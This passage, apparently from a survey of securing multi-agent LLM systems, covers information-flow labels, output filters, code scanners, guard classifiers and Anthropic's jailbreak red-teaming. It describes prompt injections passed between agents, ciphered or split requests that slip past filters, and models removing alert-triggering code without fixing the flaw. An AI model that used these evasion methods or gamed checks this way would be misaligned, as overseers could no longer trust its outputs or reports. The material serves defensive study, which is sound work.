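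Randori also has the strongest proof of any system in this section, verified with the proof checker Lean. It shows that secrets cannot affect public outputs in any agent written in Randori's language, including agents that generate code, except that an observer may still learn something from whether a program finishes. Endorsement weakens protection against outside influence but leaves the protection of secrets intact.

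Their analysis of AgentDojo helps explain the high security scores. In 97 of the 144 combinations of a bank task and an attack, the attack needs a tool or file that the plan for that task would never use, so fixing the plan in advance normally stops the attack without any labels. Only the other 47 really test the policies. The fixed plan still failed in two runs of CaMeL without policies. A user had asked CaMeL to follow a file's instructions precisely, so the planner wrote a loop that could call whichever tool the file named.

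Other work tries to reduce the number of tasks that fail because of security policies. *Sightline* (2026) estimates which inputs affected a tool call and drops the labels of the rest. On AgentDojo, it removed more unnecessary labels than six of seven alternatives and let no attack through an integrity policy. However, the estimate is statistical, so an error could remove a label that mattered. *APPA* (2026) looks for a permitted way to continue after a policy blocks an action. It completed between 64.2% and 91% of tasks on two other benchmarks, with no observed successful attacks in 1,320 protected runs. If the runs were independent, this result would still be compatible with a true attack success rate of about 0.2% (3 ÷ 1,320).

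CaMeLoT, a system by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks CaMeL's plan before any tool runs. It converts the plan into a map of its possible steps and tests the map against rules about order, such as requiring approval before payment. If the plan breaks a rule, the planner receives an example of the violation and can try again. This avoids running a plan that would have failed at its last step. Because the map handles loops conservatively, the check may reject some safe plans.

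### When a label stops at the next agent

CaMeL's guarantee covers one agent, but the shop has three models. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which one agent delegates to two others, each protected by CaMeL with no additional policies. A user asked it to send a colleague a Slack message summarizing job applicants. A hostile record in the database contained a request to send the same data to an outside email address. The database agent and the delegating agent both treated the record as data and kept to their plans. The delegating agent then included the summary in its instruction to the notification agent, whose planner treated the whole instruction as a trusted request and added the email to its plan.

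The shop would have the same problem if B's instruction to C contained words from Ana's email. The researchers show that, under mild assumptions, any such system with more than one agent and an untrusted source fails their definition of control-flow integrity. Their solution, multi-CaMeL, sends trusted instructions and untrusted data separately, and the receiving planner sees only the instructions. On a version of AgentDojo for several agents, the attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. CaMeL in each agent therefore stopped nearly all of the benchmark's attacks, but this doesn't rule out a custom-built attack getting through. Multi-CaMeL completes fewer tasks, though the loss was modest for the strongest models.

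Label creep spreads when agents pass labels to one another. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) simulated this with abstract tasks and no language models, and measured the share of tool calls that ended up with a sensitive label. With five agents and four sensitive calls among twenty, sending messages through a central hub raised this share by about 5 percentage points compared with direct connections. Giving the sensitive tools to a few agents lowered the share, as did adding agents, although the number of links to monitor could grow with the square of the number of agents. No layout prevented label creep entirely. A real policy would block only some of the labelled calls, so the simulation shows which designs are better but not how many tasks a product would lose.

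### What the labels do not cover

A label records who could have influenced a value, not whether the value is true. If Ana's email claims that an undamaged phone is broken, the quarantined model will extract the claim correctly, and a policy that lets customers report damage will accept it. Costa and colleagues give the example of an email that makes the quarantined model return an empty summary. The two attacks that succeeded against Randori were of this kind. The user had asked the agent to follow the payment instructions in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Garby and colleagues note that similar cases account for the remaining successful attacks on several independent systems, and regard such cases as the limit of the method.

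The policies themselves can be too loose. Under FIDES's test policies, an agent that had read untrusted text could still post Slack messages if they contained no web addresses and went only to people allowed to read the data. An attacker could therefore put false text in front of colleagues. Tallam and Miller warn that CaMeL does not inspect the text it shows to a person, who may follow an instruction that the system would have blocked. They also list indirect ways data can leak, such as through the number of times a loop contacts an outside site.

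A policy also needs sinks it can describe. *INFUSE* (2026) added a control modelled on CaMeL to agents that use a command shell, and found no measurable drop in successful attacks. The researchers limit this conclusion to their adaptation. One plausible difficulty is that a shell accepts almost any action as a line of text, whereas an email tool has a separate recipient field that a policy can check.

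Labels also do little to help with insecure outputs. If every input is labeled trusted and model B misreads the delivery date, the wrong date is labeled trusted too.

### Why a filter that reads the text cannot be complete

An orchestrator may therefore want a validator that judges content as well. Two theoretical results limit what it can achieve.

Glukhov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, distinguish semantic censorship, which judges what a text means, from syntactic censorship, which judges its form. They argue that semantic censorship of outputs is impossible if the model follows instructions well enough. A user can, for example, ask for the answer in a cipher that the filter can't read. They also show that the problem can be undecidable, meaning that no program can answer correctly in every case. For instance, no filter can predict for every piece of generated code whether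 it will ever delete a file. Finally, in what they call mosaic prompting, a user can request several permissible pieces and assemble them into something the filter would have blocked.

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball et al., 2025) shows that filtering harmful prompts and filtering harmful outputs can both be computationally intractable, under standard cryptographic assumptions that certain problems take too long to solve. The result applies to filters outside the model that can observe its inputs and outputs but not its internal workings. Suppose a prompt hides its request inside a puzzle that the model has enough computing power to solve but the filter does not. The filter cannot distinguish this prompt from one with a harmless puzzle.

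These assumptions fit many deployed validators fairly well. A guard classifier, a model trained to label texts as allowed or not allowed, is often smaller than the model it protects and runs outside it. But both results concern the worst case, so they show that some unsafe texts will get through without estimating how many an orchestrator will encounter. A filter that an expert can defeat may still stop most ordinary attacks.

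The danger also depends on whether the recipient can decode the text. Glukhov and colleagues' argument applies most directly to a user who wants the forbidden answer and knows the cipher. A database does not decode ciphers, so an encrypted query from model C would fail. But another model might decode the message, and so might an outsider who receives it. GitHub's agent posted secrets in encoded form, and GitHub's scanner missed them.

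Checks on form avoid most of this problem. If model A may return only one of six complaint categories, the validator can check the output against that list without interpreting it. Each message can still carry log₂ 6 ≈ 2.6 bits, so an attacker who controlled A's choices and could see them could leak a 128-bit access key in about 50 messages. The shop could make that impractical by limiting how many messages one customer can trigger. Generated code has no short list of permitted outputs, so a scanner that judges what code will do has to accept some misses, some false alarms or both.

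## Experiments on scanning generated code

Several research groups have measured how many flaws code scanners miss and how many false alarms they raise. Scanners matter most for whole programs, because a service can check a single database query against exact rules and package names against an approved list. Nearly all the experiments test insecure code that no attacker had shaped, so scanners would probably catch a smaller share of flaws if an attacker could shape the code.

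### How a static analyser reads a program

A static analyser examines source code without running it. When some code matches one of its rules, it raises an alert that names the rule and the line. Suppose the shop asks a coding agent for a function that shrinks customers' photos of broken phones, and the agent writes this:

```python
def shrink_photo(filename):
    command = "resize " + filename + " small.png"
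    subprocess.run(command, shell=True)
```

The function works on ordinary photos, but it passes the whole text to a command shell, so a customer who names the file also controls part of the command.

Bandit, an analyser for Python, turns the program into a syntax tree, as the shop's validator did with SQL, and runs a set of small security checks on it. Semgrep's rules follow the syntax of the code they are meant to match. A rule against calling the shell in this way would flag the last line. It would probably flag that line even if the filename always came from a fixed list in the shop's own code, where no customer could change it.

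CodeQL, GitHub's analyser, can distinguish the two cases. It stores the program in a database and follows data from where it enters to where it could do harm (the sinks), even across several functions. If the filename comes from a customer's upload, CodeQL can report the path from the upload to the shell. This takes longer than matching patterns and depends on knowing which entry points and sinks matter. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (Lunghi, Djire and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which fixed lists of entry points and sinks caused both false alarms and misses because they did not account for the application's purpose.

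The agent could repair the function by avoiding the shell. Other flaws have no pattern for a rule to match. For example, if the agent writes a page that shows an order to anyone who types its number, each line may be ordinary. The page lacks a permission check, and only someone who knows the shop's policy can tell that it needs one.

### Where the scanner goes

An orchestrator can scan code while the model is still writing it. It runs the analyser after each line and makes the model backtrack when there is an alert. The analyser must be fast enough to keep up, which rules out CodeQL, and the unfinished code must be valid enough to parse.

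Scanning just before execution suits an agent that writes a script and runs it immediately. The scanner can check the complete program, but a user may be waiting for the result. A scan before merging, when a project accepts a change into its shared code, can take minutes, and a person can review doubtful alerts. However, it is too late to stop any code the agent has already run while working on the change.

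*LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of scanning code before it is merged. A developer asks an agent to filter users by email domain, and the agent copies a popular example from the web that inserts the user's text directly into an SQL query. The example contains no prompt injection, so a filter for hostile instructions would not flag it. The code scanner rejects the change, and the agent tries again until the scanner accepts its code. This gives the agent a reason to write code that raises no alert, but such code may still be insecure.

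### CodeShield

The scanner in that example is CodeShield, part of an open-source set of validators that Meta also uses in its own products. It combines Semgrep rules with simple text patterns and covers more than 50 types of weakness. Meta built it as a cascade: a cheap check screens everything and sends only suspicious items to a costlier one. The first scan takes about 60 milliseconds and the second about 300. In Meta's own use, the first scan settled about 90% of inputs, so the average delay is roughly

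60 + 0.1 × 300 = 90 milliseconds,

although complex programs take longer.

Chennabasappa and colleagues tested CodeShield on generated code that people had labelled by hand, with 50 samples in each of several languages. They report that it identified insecure code with 96% precision and 79% recall, so it missed about one in five insecure samples. CodeShield's second scan cannot catch a flaw that the first scan passes, so the first scan limits the recall of the two together.

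As with the shop's queries, precision would be lower where unsafe code is rarer. If half of the labelled code was insecure, precision would fall to about 56% where only 5% of code is insecure. The labelled code also dates from 2024, and current models may make different mistakes.

### How much generated code is insecure

In *BaxBench*, Vero, Mündler and colleagues (2025) asked models to write complete backend applications, the part of a web service that runs on the server. The benchmark has 392 tasks, which combine 28 scenarios with 14 programming frameworks. The researchers tested whether each application worked, then attacked the running application with exploits written by experts. When *BaxBench* appeared, the best model wrote correct code for 62% of tasks, and the attacks succeeded on about half of each model's correct programs.

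Later models do better. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (Farinha, 2026) quotes the benchmark's published result for Claude Opus 4.5, which wrote correct and secure code for 56.1% of tasks, and for 68.6% when the prompt named the weaknesses the tests would check. Farinha also ran the newer Opus 4.7 as a coding agent on the 28 scenarios. It produced correct and secure programs for 16 of them in one framework and 18 in another.

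Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, tested six newer agents on harder tasks and got much worse results. They started from 150 real vulnerabilities and removed the code around each one. The agent had to rewrite a function, a file or a larger part of the project from a description that didn't mention security. Between 73.6% and 91.3% of the agents' programs worked, but the best agent, Claude Fable 5, wrote working, secure programs for only 25.1% of the 450 tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol did so for 24.7%, and about 72% of its working programs were insecure.

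The different tasks probably explain most of the gap between these results and those on BaxBench. Wu and colleagues built every task around a place where programmers had already made a security mistake, and they favoured large projects and complicated fixes. Their 25% is therefore a poor estimate for ordinary code, but another benchmark produced a similar figure. In the spring of 2026, the most secure pairing of agent and model on *Agent Security League*, a benchmark from the security vendor Endor Labs, scored 84.9% for working code and 24.0% for secure code.

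In one of Wu and colleagues' cases, Kimi K3 rebuilt a Java class that imports uploaded archives. It tested its own work, fixed an unrelated error in handling damaged archives, and passed all 14 of the benchmark's functional tests. But it read the uploaded files with a default loader that lets a file specify which program objects to create, and failed all four security tests. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used a safer loader and passed. A pattern rule could check for this mistake because it is a single recognisable call.

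Other mistakes are less visible in the code. The six agents wrote programs that were both working and secure in 34.3% of attempts at memory-safety tasks, where the defence is usually a local check, such as whether an index is within bounds. The rate was 2.4% for code that must refuse to send requests to certain destinations, and 0.7% for code that must withhold certain data. Whether the code should reveal a customer's address depends on who is asking and why. A scanner can flag every request to a user-supplied destination, but it cannot determine which destinations the shop meant to refuse.

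Asking a model for secure code helps to some extent. Wu and colleagues added one sentence to each task asking for code free of plausible vulnerabilities. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 24.7% to 46.2%, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro's rose only from 18.0% to 19.1%. Scores for withholding data and refusing destinations stayed near the bottom, so an orchestrator would probably have to state those policies explicitly.

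Farinha tried a similar approach, using software to select requirements from his own security manual for each task. In his BaxBench runs with Opus 4.5, the share of working programs that resisted every attack rose from 65% to 86%. But fewer programs worked, and the number that were both correct and secure rose only from 17 to 18 out of 28. Some of the stricter programs failed because they rejected the short passwords used in the tests.

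### How much the analysers caught

Lunghi and colleagues examined whether analysers catch these flaws and whether their alerts help a model avoid them. They used two Qwen2.5 models, with 14 and 72 billion parameters, and the much newer DeepSeek-V4.1-flash. They used each benchmark's separate test oracle to decide whether a program was really insecure, so that the analysers were not judged by their own alerts.

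The three benchmarks differ in how well alerts match real flaws. SecEvalPlus has 140 Python tasks with functional and security tests, and many of its weaknesses have no recognisable pattern. The researchers took the 84 Python tasks from BaxBench that need only one file. RiskyPy has 73 tasks and should suit the analysers best, because its creators kept a task only if Bandit or Semgrep raised an alert on a model's solution. It has no security tests, and another language model judged whether each program was secure.

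These are the results for working programs that DeepSeek-V4.1-flash wrote without help. The false positive rates follow from the study's other figures.

| Benchmark | Working programs that were insecure | Recall | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecEvalPlus | 62.0% | 4.2% | about 2% | 75.0% |
| BaxBench | 41.0% | 32.4% | about 36% | 38.6% |
| RiskyPy | 45.5% | 93.8% | about 86% | 47.6% |

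Across all three models, the analysers flagged at most 5.6% of the working but insecure programs on SecEvalPlus. On RiskyPy, they flagged between 80% and 94% of the insecure programs, but they also flagged most of the safe ones.

An alert is informative only if insecure programs trigger it more often than safe ones do, meaning that recall is higher than the false positive rate. On RiskyPy, the difference was small. On BaxBench, DeepSeek's safe programs were slightly more likely to be flagged than its insecure ones. Precision on SecEvalPlus was 75%, but flagging programs at random would have given 62%, because that share of the programs was insecure.

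These results don't necessarily contradict CodeShield's 79% recall. People labelled the insecure code in CodeShield's test, while SecEvalPlus tests check what a program does when it runs. People reading code tend to notice the same suspicious calls that the rules describe. The rules and programming languages also differed. Even so, developers of an orchestrator who rely on the 79% figure may overestimate how many exploitable programs CodeShield will stop.

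### Giving the alerts back to the model

Analysers could still be useful if their alerts led a model to write better code. Lunghi and colleagues compared seven strategies, including a baseline with no guidance. The scores below are for DeepSeek-V4.1-flash on RiskyPy, and the last column gives output tokens relative to the baseline.

| Strategy | What the model receives | Working and secure | Output tokens |
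|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | The task alone | 52.5% | 1.0 |
| Self-Refine | Its own criticism of the finished program | 63.5% | 18.3 |
| FDSP | Bandit's report and candidate fixes | 66.2% | 9.8 |
| FDSP with Semgrep | Semgrep's report and candidate fixes | 61.6% | 8.5 |
| PromSec | A graph of the program, altered to reduce Bandit's alerts | 44.7% | 24.1 |
| Comment | The alert, as a comment inside the code | 45.7% | 1.9 |
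| Steering | The alert and a recommended fix, in the prompt | 64.4% | 1.7 |

Comment and Steering are the researchers' own designs, and both act during generation. In Steering, Semgrep checks the code after each complete line. If it raises an alert, the software stops the model, deletes the flagged line and everything after it, and adds the alert to the prompt with a prewritten fix for the rule that triggered it. The model then continues from the remaining code. If the same alert returns, the model starts writing the program again from the beginning, because an early choice, such as which package to import, may keep causing the same mistake. The software allows five rollbacks.

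Steering raised the share of DeepSeek's programs that were both working and secure by 11.9 percentage points while using less than twice as many tokens as the baseline. But because it stopped after every line, it took 9.6 times as long as the baseline on RiskyPy, compared with 8.0 times for FDSP. The baseline took only two seconds per program, so the delay may be acceptable for code that nobody is waiting to run.

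Self-Refine used no analyser but came within a percentage point of Steering, so much of the gain seems to come from making the model review its code again. The analyser mainly made this more efficient.

No strategy significantly improved the share of working and secure programs for either Qwen model. Both could often make a local change, such as replacing an XML parser with a safer one, but broke programs that needed restructuring. When Semgrep flagged code that evaluates text as a program, Steering fixed 21 of 33 DeepSeek samples and broke none. With the larger Qwen model, it fixed 2 of 63 and broke 23. The Qwen models are older as well as smaller, so the comparison doesn't show which difference matters, but it suggests that an orchestrator should try the strategy on the model it uses.

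### When the alert is wrong

BaxBench runs its applications in containers, isolated environments that the tests reach over a network, so each task requires the server to accept connections from outside its container. One Semgrep rule flags this setting because it can expose a server on an ordinary machine to strangers. In BaxBench, the alert is a false positive, and following it makes the application unreachable.

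Lunghi and colleagues told the models to follow a recommendation only if it did not conflict with the task, but the models still removed the required setting in 79 of 83 cases where the program had worked without guidance. The researchers call this overcompliance. A developer who gets too many false alarms tends to ignore them, which leaves working code alone, but these models broke the program by following the analyser's recommendations.

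With Steering, the share of DeepSeek's BaxBench applications that an attack could exploit fell from 32.1% to 22.2%. But the share that worked also fell, from 65.9% to 48.0%, and the share that both worked and were secure fell from 38.9% to 28.6%. Some exploits failed only because nobody could reach the application's server. If the shop tracked only successful attacks, it would have recorded an improvement in security.

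Models do not follow every alert. When Semgrep flagged requests to user-supplied addresses, which many RiskyPy tasks require, DeepSeek kept the request in 53.4% of cases. The researchers advise filtering out alerts that conflict with the task before the model receives them. An orchestrator can do this for settings it controls, such as how its servers accept connections. Filtering is harder when the conflict depends on what a particular customer asked for.

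### Grading a scanner with the same scanner

Four of the strategies (Comment, Steering and the two versions of FDSP) gave alerts directly to the models. Each was tested on three models, making 12 comparisons with the baseline on RiskyPy. When the researchers counted a program as a success if it worked and raised no alerts, all 12 showed significant improvements, of 12.3 to 48.4 percentage points. When they used the independent judge instead, only FDSP with DeepSeek and Steering with DeepSeek showed significant improvements.

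The clearest example is FDSP with Semgrep on the smaller Qwen model. The share of programs that worked and raised no alerts rose from 17.8% to 46.6%, but the share that worked and were secure fell from 31.5% to 27.4%. The model had removed the code that triggered alerts, but this did not always remove the vulnerability and sometimes broke the program.

A strategy that uses an analyser's alerts to change code will reduce those alerts, so counting them afterwards mostly tests whether the strategy worked as designed. It also makes the remaining flaws harder to find, because the analyser no longer flags the programs that contain them. Switching to another analyser may not solve the problem. Bandit and Semgrep share rules for the most common patterns in these benchmarks, and their alerts on RiskyPy rose and fell together.

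The other ten comparisons don't rule out an effect, because RiskyPy has only 73 tasks and a real improvement of a few points could easily fail to reach significance. However, seven of the 12 estimates were below zero, so the results don't look like consistent small gains that a larger test would confirm.

The judge is also imperfect. Two software engineers labelled 50 programs and agreed on only 33, mainly because one was much stricter. The judge agreed with one engineer on 74% of the programs and with the other on 72%. Where the engineers agreed with each other, the judge agreed with them on 84.9% of the programs. Random errors by the judge could hide some real gains. But SecEvalPlus and BaxBench used executable tests instead of the judge, and no strategy significantly improved the share of programs that were both working and secure on either benchmark.

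The same caution applies to studies that measure insecurity only by counting alerts. In *LLM-CSEC*, Shahid, Ahmed and Ranjan (2025) asked ten models to write C and C++ programs, once as a general assistant and once as an assistant good at security, and analysed the results with CodeQL, Snyk Code and CodeShield. The models are old now, but the method is still common. Fewer alerts for the second assistant would show that it avoided certain patterns. To show that its code was safer, the researchers would also have to attack the programs or have experts review them.

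Lunghi and colleagues tested two pattern-based analysers with untuned rules on single Python files. Only 11 of Semgrep's 225 rules interrupted Steering. An analyser that follows data through a program might do better, as might an agent that can run its code to check whether a fix broke it.

### Attacking the running program

Dynamic testing means running the program, usually in a sandbox, and observing how it responds to hostile input. It can find flaws that have no recognisable pattern for a rule to match. For example, a test can expose a missing permission check by logging in as one customer and requesting another customer's order. A successful attack also leaves little doubt that the vulnerability is real. However, somebody has to write the tests, and a newly generated program has none.

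*AutoBaxBuilder* (2025) uses a model to create new scenarios with functional tests and exploits. Its results agreed closely with those from BaxBench's expert-written tests, and its security tests were more thorough. This is encouraging for orchestrators, but the system was designed to build benchmarks, which can reuse each scenario on many models, whereas the shop would need new tests for each new program. A model that overlooked a policy when writing the code might also overlook it when writing the tests.

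Security tests also need checking. Wu and colleagues' experts found that many existing tests for known vulnerabilities examined the source text instead of the program's behavior, so a solution could sometimes pass by including particular comments. They rewrote the tests to attack the running program. As a control, they pasted the lines of the correct fix into the vulnerable code as comments and required the tests to reject the result.

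A program that does nothing will pass every security test, so both benchmarks also require the program to work. Security tests can also be inconclusive. In Farinha's runs with Opus 4.5, the exploits could not fully assess 5 of the 28 baseline programs and 10 of the 28 written with his requirements, because stricter programs rejected the inputs that the exploits needed. A rejection may be good security or a bug, so an orchestrator should record such a program as untested and send it for review instead of counting it as safe.

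### A second model as reviewer

A second model can review the code without tests and consider policies that no scanner rule describes. Wu and colleagues argue for such a review because different models write secure code for different tasks. Claude Fable 5 wrote working, secure programs for 113 of the 450 tasks, while at least one of the six agents did so for 198 (44.0%).

This evidence is indirect because no agent reviewed another's code. The shop would also need to tell which of the six agents' versions was secure to get 198 secure programs, which is the problem it was trying to solve. No agent wrote a secure program for the remaining 252 tasks, and a reviewer drawn from the same six may not recognise those flaws either.

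Self-Refine gives more direct evidence, though for a model reviewing its own work. On RiskyPy, it improved DeepSeek's results by 11.0 points. The larger Qwen model's estimate fell by 9.1 points because many of its revised programs no longer worked, but the drop was not statistically significant. On SecEvalPlus and BaxBench, self-review changed the results very little for any model.

Finding flaws in existing code is difficult even for the strongest models. *DeepsecBench*, a benchmark made by the company Vercel, combines recall and precision into one score. GPT-5.6 Sol ranked first at launch with 35.58, in a run that cost $55.98 and took 3 hours and 39 minutes. The combined score does not show whether a model missed many flaws or raised many false alarms, and one of these errors may matter much more than the other for an orchestrator.

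Using a scanner and a reviewer together raises recall if they miss different flaws. If their errors are independent,

combined recall = 1 − (1 − scanner's recall) × (1 − reviewer's recall).

Suppose a reviewer catches half of the insecure programs. On code like SecEvalPlus, adding a scanner with 5.6% recall would raise the share caught to about 53%. On code like RiskyPy, a scanner with 93.8% recall would raise it to about 97%, but it would also flag most of the safe programs, and the reviewer would have to dismiss those alerts. The shop could keep the few rules that have a clear local fix, such as replacing the XML parser, and have the reviewer focus on permissions and private data.

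## Classifiers that screen outputs, tested by red teams and in live traffic

Much of what the shop's models send each other is ordinary prose. Model B's reply could insult a customer or reveal where someone else lives and still pass both a parser and a code scanner. An orchestrator can screen for such replies with a guard classifier, which returns either a label or a score for how likely the text is to break a policy.

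### How a guard learns a policy

Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes how Alibaba's researchers trained an open family of guard models. They first wrote a policy with categories such as violence, self-harm and personal information, and three severity levels: safe, unsafe, and "controversial" for content whose harm depends on the context. They then built a training set of more than 1.19 million examples, about 59% of them responses and the rest prompts.

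1. Language models wrote prompts for each category. The researchers paired unsafe prompts with harmless ones in similar words, such as a question about making a bomb and one about making a cake, so that the guard would not learn to flag the word "make".
2. Other models answered the prompts. Models with safety training rarely write unsafe answers, so the researchers got those from models without it.
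3. Several Qwen models labelled the examples and voted. On a small set that people had labelled, the severity labels reached an F1 score above 0.9. F1 combines precision and recall into one number, with 1 as the best score.
4. The researchers split the data in half. On each half they trained a stricter and a more lenient guard, which then labelled the other half. Examples on which the two disagreed became "controversial".
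5. A larger model helped to correct the remaining labelling errors.

The policy covers leaked addresses and passwords, so this guard could be useful for B's replies. It would probably miss model C's unrestricted database query, because the query contains no personal information. The customers' data appears only after the database runs the query.

Newer guards tend to have more training data, and some let developers change the policy. *TRACE* (2026) lists 13,997 training examples for Meta's first Llama Guard (2023) and 2.8 million for YuFeng-XGuard (2026). YuFeng-XGuard also explains its judgments and accepts custom risk categories. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* describes a guard that applies a policy the developer writes. The shop could write a rule against promising refunds without first collecting examples of bad promises. OpenAI recommends this guard where good, explainable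 labels matter more than speed. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* describes a test that applied several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if every label was right. The guard did better than the general-purpose model gpt-5-thinking on this test, which OpenAI ran itself.

### Where to set the threshold

When a guard returns a score, the orchestrator flags every output that scores above a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more unsafe outputs but also flags more safe ones. Qwen3Guard offers a simpler choice between a strict mode, which treats controversial text as unsafe, and a loose mode, which treats it as safe.

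The choice between loose and strict mode can matter more than which guard the orchestrator uses. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) compared 14 guards on 79,331 prompts. Switching Qwen3Guard from loose to strict mode raised its recall from 46.75% to 83.97%, which would move it from tenth to first by recall, but lowered its precision from 89.12% to 68.79%. These figures imply that its false positive rate rose from about 7% to about 46%, so an orchestrator that used strict mode on similar text would block nearly half of the safe messages.

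Harsh and colleagues tested only prompts, and the difference is probably smaller for outputs. In the Qwen Team's own tests on the main English benchmarks, the two modes of the 4-billion-parameter guard differed by up to 14.5 points of F1 on prompts but by only about 5 on responses. On Arabic prompts from another benchmark, they differed by about 44 points. The team's published averages use whichever mode did better on each benchmark. An orchestrator has to use one mode, chosen before traffic arrives, so its scores will probably be somewhat lower.

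A larger guard is not necessarily better. In the same comparison, Llama Guard, with 12 billion parameters, caught 33% of the unsafe prompts, and gpt-oss-safeguard, with 20 billion, caught 25%. The gpt-oss-safeguard result may depend heavily on the policy the testers gave it. All the safe examples came from one dataset, whose labels depend on an automated toxicity score, so the ranking may not hold for customer emails.

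### PLLuM's proxy

*PLLuM* (Kocoń, Piasecki and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of Polish language models and Guard, the validator in front of them. Guard is a proxy, a program that passes messages between an application and a model, and it can check messages in both directions. It accepts requests in the same format as OpenAI's service, so developers can add it without rewriting their applications.

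The proxy runs a set of interchangeable validators:

- Three classifiers look for harmful content, erotic content and verbal aggression.
- Lists of words and patterns catch slurs, known attack phrases and some personal data.
- A separate detector replaces names, addresses and telephone numbers with placeholders.
- If a classifier flags a response, Guard can ask the model to revise it or refuse.

Any Python function can also be a validator, so the shop could put its schema checks in the same place. When B requests an order lookup, the proxy could check the request's format and then screen the text.

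On 1,600 test items not used for training, Guard had 92% recall and 97% precision for adversarial prompts. Among the separate classifiers, the one for harmful content, trained on about 683,000 examples, had 94% recall and 91% precision, while the one for aggression, trained on about 25,000, had 68% recall and 64% precision. The reported F1 of 0.76 for aggression does not match its recall and precision, which give about 0.66, so the researchers either calculated it differently or made an error.

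A proxy of this kind has no information about the sink unless the application supplies it. The placeholders work well in a reply that anyone might read, but they would ruin a message telling the courier where to deliver Ana's replacement phone. The shop would therefore need separate sets of validators for the courier and the support page.

### Holding a reply or checking it as it streams

Chat services usually display a response while the model is still writing it. A validator can hold the response until it has checked all of it, or check and release the text in parts. Kocoń and colleagues built both modes into Guard.

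| | Held response | Streamed response |
|---|---|---|
| What Guard checks | The complete text | One sentence at a time |
| What the user sees before a violation | Nothing | Every sentence released so far |
| What Guard does after a violation | Asks for a repair and checks again, or sends a fixed text | Stops the response and sends a refusal |

Suppose B writes a 300-token reply at 60 tokens a second. Holding the reply until it has been checked makes the customer wait five seconds, plus the time for the check. With streaming, a first sentence of 20 tokens could appear after about a third of a second. But if the fourth sentence reveals part of another customer's order and the guard detects this only in the fifth, the customer has already read the fourth. The guard does not attempt repairs during streaming, because withdrawing text would require changes to the page that displays it.

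Other guards, such as the streaming version of Qwen3Guard, label every new token, in its case with a small classifier added to the last layer of a language model. To train it, the Qwen Team had to find where each unsafe response first became unsafe. They cut the responses off at successive tokens, had several models continue from each cut, and used the non-streaming Qwen3Guard to judge the results. A second model then checked the chosen position. The team reports only a modest loss of accuracy compared with checking complete responses.

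*NExT-Guard* (2026) disputes this, arguing that the 8-billion-parameter streaming version reacts too strongly to individual tokens. *SentGuard* (2026) instead holds text briefly and judges the response at the end of each sentence. Both papers propose competing methods, so neither is a neutral comparison. Many older guards cannot check individual tokens during generation. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) lists WildGuard, ShieldGemma and two versions of Llama Guard as lacking this ability.

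Stopping the text is also less useful when the sink acts immediately. In the EchoLeak attack, private data leaked as soon as the browser requested an image. If a streamed reply contains an image address with private data in it, the browser may request the image before the guard has checked the next sentence. So the shop should hold links and images until they pass their own check, even if it streams the words around them.

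Queries and tool calls rarely need streaming. A database cannot use half a query, so the shop can check C's finished query without adding much to the customer's wait. The same is true of A's summary if B starts only when the summary is complete.

### Anthropic's first classifiers

The most extensive published tests of output classifiers come from Anthropic, which uses these classifiers to stop its Claude models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The attackers in these tests are users who try to jailbreak the model, or get it to produce content it should refuse. A universal jailbreak, a single method that works for most questions in a field, is more dangerous than a jailbreak that gets one answer, because making a weapon takes many steps.

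Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, trained classifiers on examples generated from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and restricted topics. A model without refusal training wrote questions and answers for each topic, and the researchers added translations, paraphrases and versions that used known jailbreak methods. One classifier checked the user's input. Another read only the output and estimated at every token whether the complete response would be harmful. If its score passed a threshold, the system stopped the response.

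The researchers invited 405 people to attack a prototype and estimate that participants spent about 4,720 hours on it. Participants submitted 113 reports, none of which answered all ten target questions in even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, too much for use in a product.

A later version of the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations, or about 19 more refusals. It needed 23.7% more computing than the unguarded model. In automated tests it blocked more than 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% without the classifiers. The human testers did not attack this version, so its low refusal rate and the prototype's results against human testers come from different systems.

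One apparent universal jailbreak resulted from a programming error rather than a misclassification. The error let users receive up to 128 more tokens, enough for several sentences or a password, after the output classifier had flagged a response.

### Why an output can look harmless by itself

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found two general ways around the older design. An attacker could split a request into pieces that looked harmless separately and have the model combine them. An attacker could also ask the model to disguise its answer, for example by using harmless names for sensitive things. The output classifier then received text that looked harmless, because the information needed to interpret it was in the input.

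The shop has the same problem on a smaller scale. Suppose a hostile email lists two addresses and asks B to write "the blue option" if Cara lives at the first. B's reply, "The blue option is available", contains no address, so a guard that reads only the reply has no basis for blocking it. Glukhov and colleagues' theoretical argument about ciphers implies that any filter without the key will fail this way.

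Disguising answers often makes the model less capable. Two attacks that combined split requests with disguised answers lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% in one case and 49% in the other. This loss gives some protection against people seeking help with complicated chemistry, but it would hardly help the shop, since a model needs little skill to reveal one address.

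Anthropic's solution is an exchange classifier, which evaluates the input and the output together. It first checks the prompt, then checks new tokens in batches as the model writes, each time with the prompt and the earlier part of the response as context. This required no special training, because the existing input classifier also worked well on whole exchanges. The exchange classifier used about 50% more compute than the older pair of classifiers, mainly because a larger model now processed the outputs.

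Testers found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to a rebuilt version of the older system and 2 in 226,000 queries to the exchange classifier. A vulnerability counted as high-risk if a single method drew out answers to more than five of eight target questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Four of the 13 produced answers to all eight questions, after an average of 27 hours' work. One of the two found against the exchange classifier also produced all eight, and its discoverer reported spending 100 hours on it.

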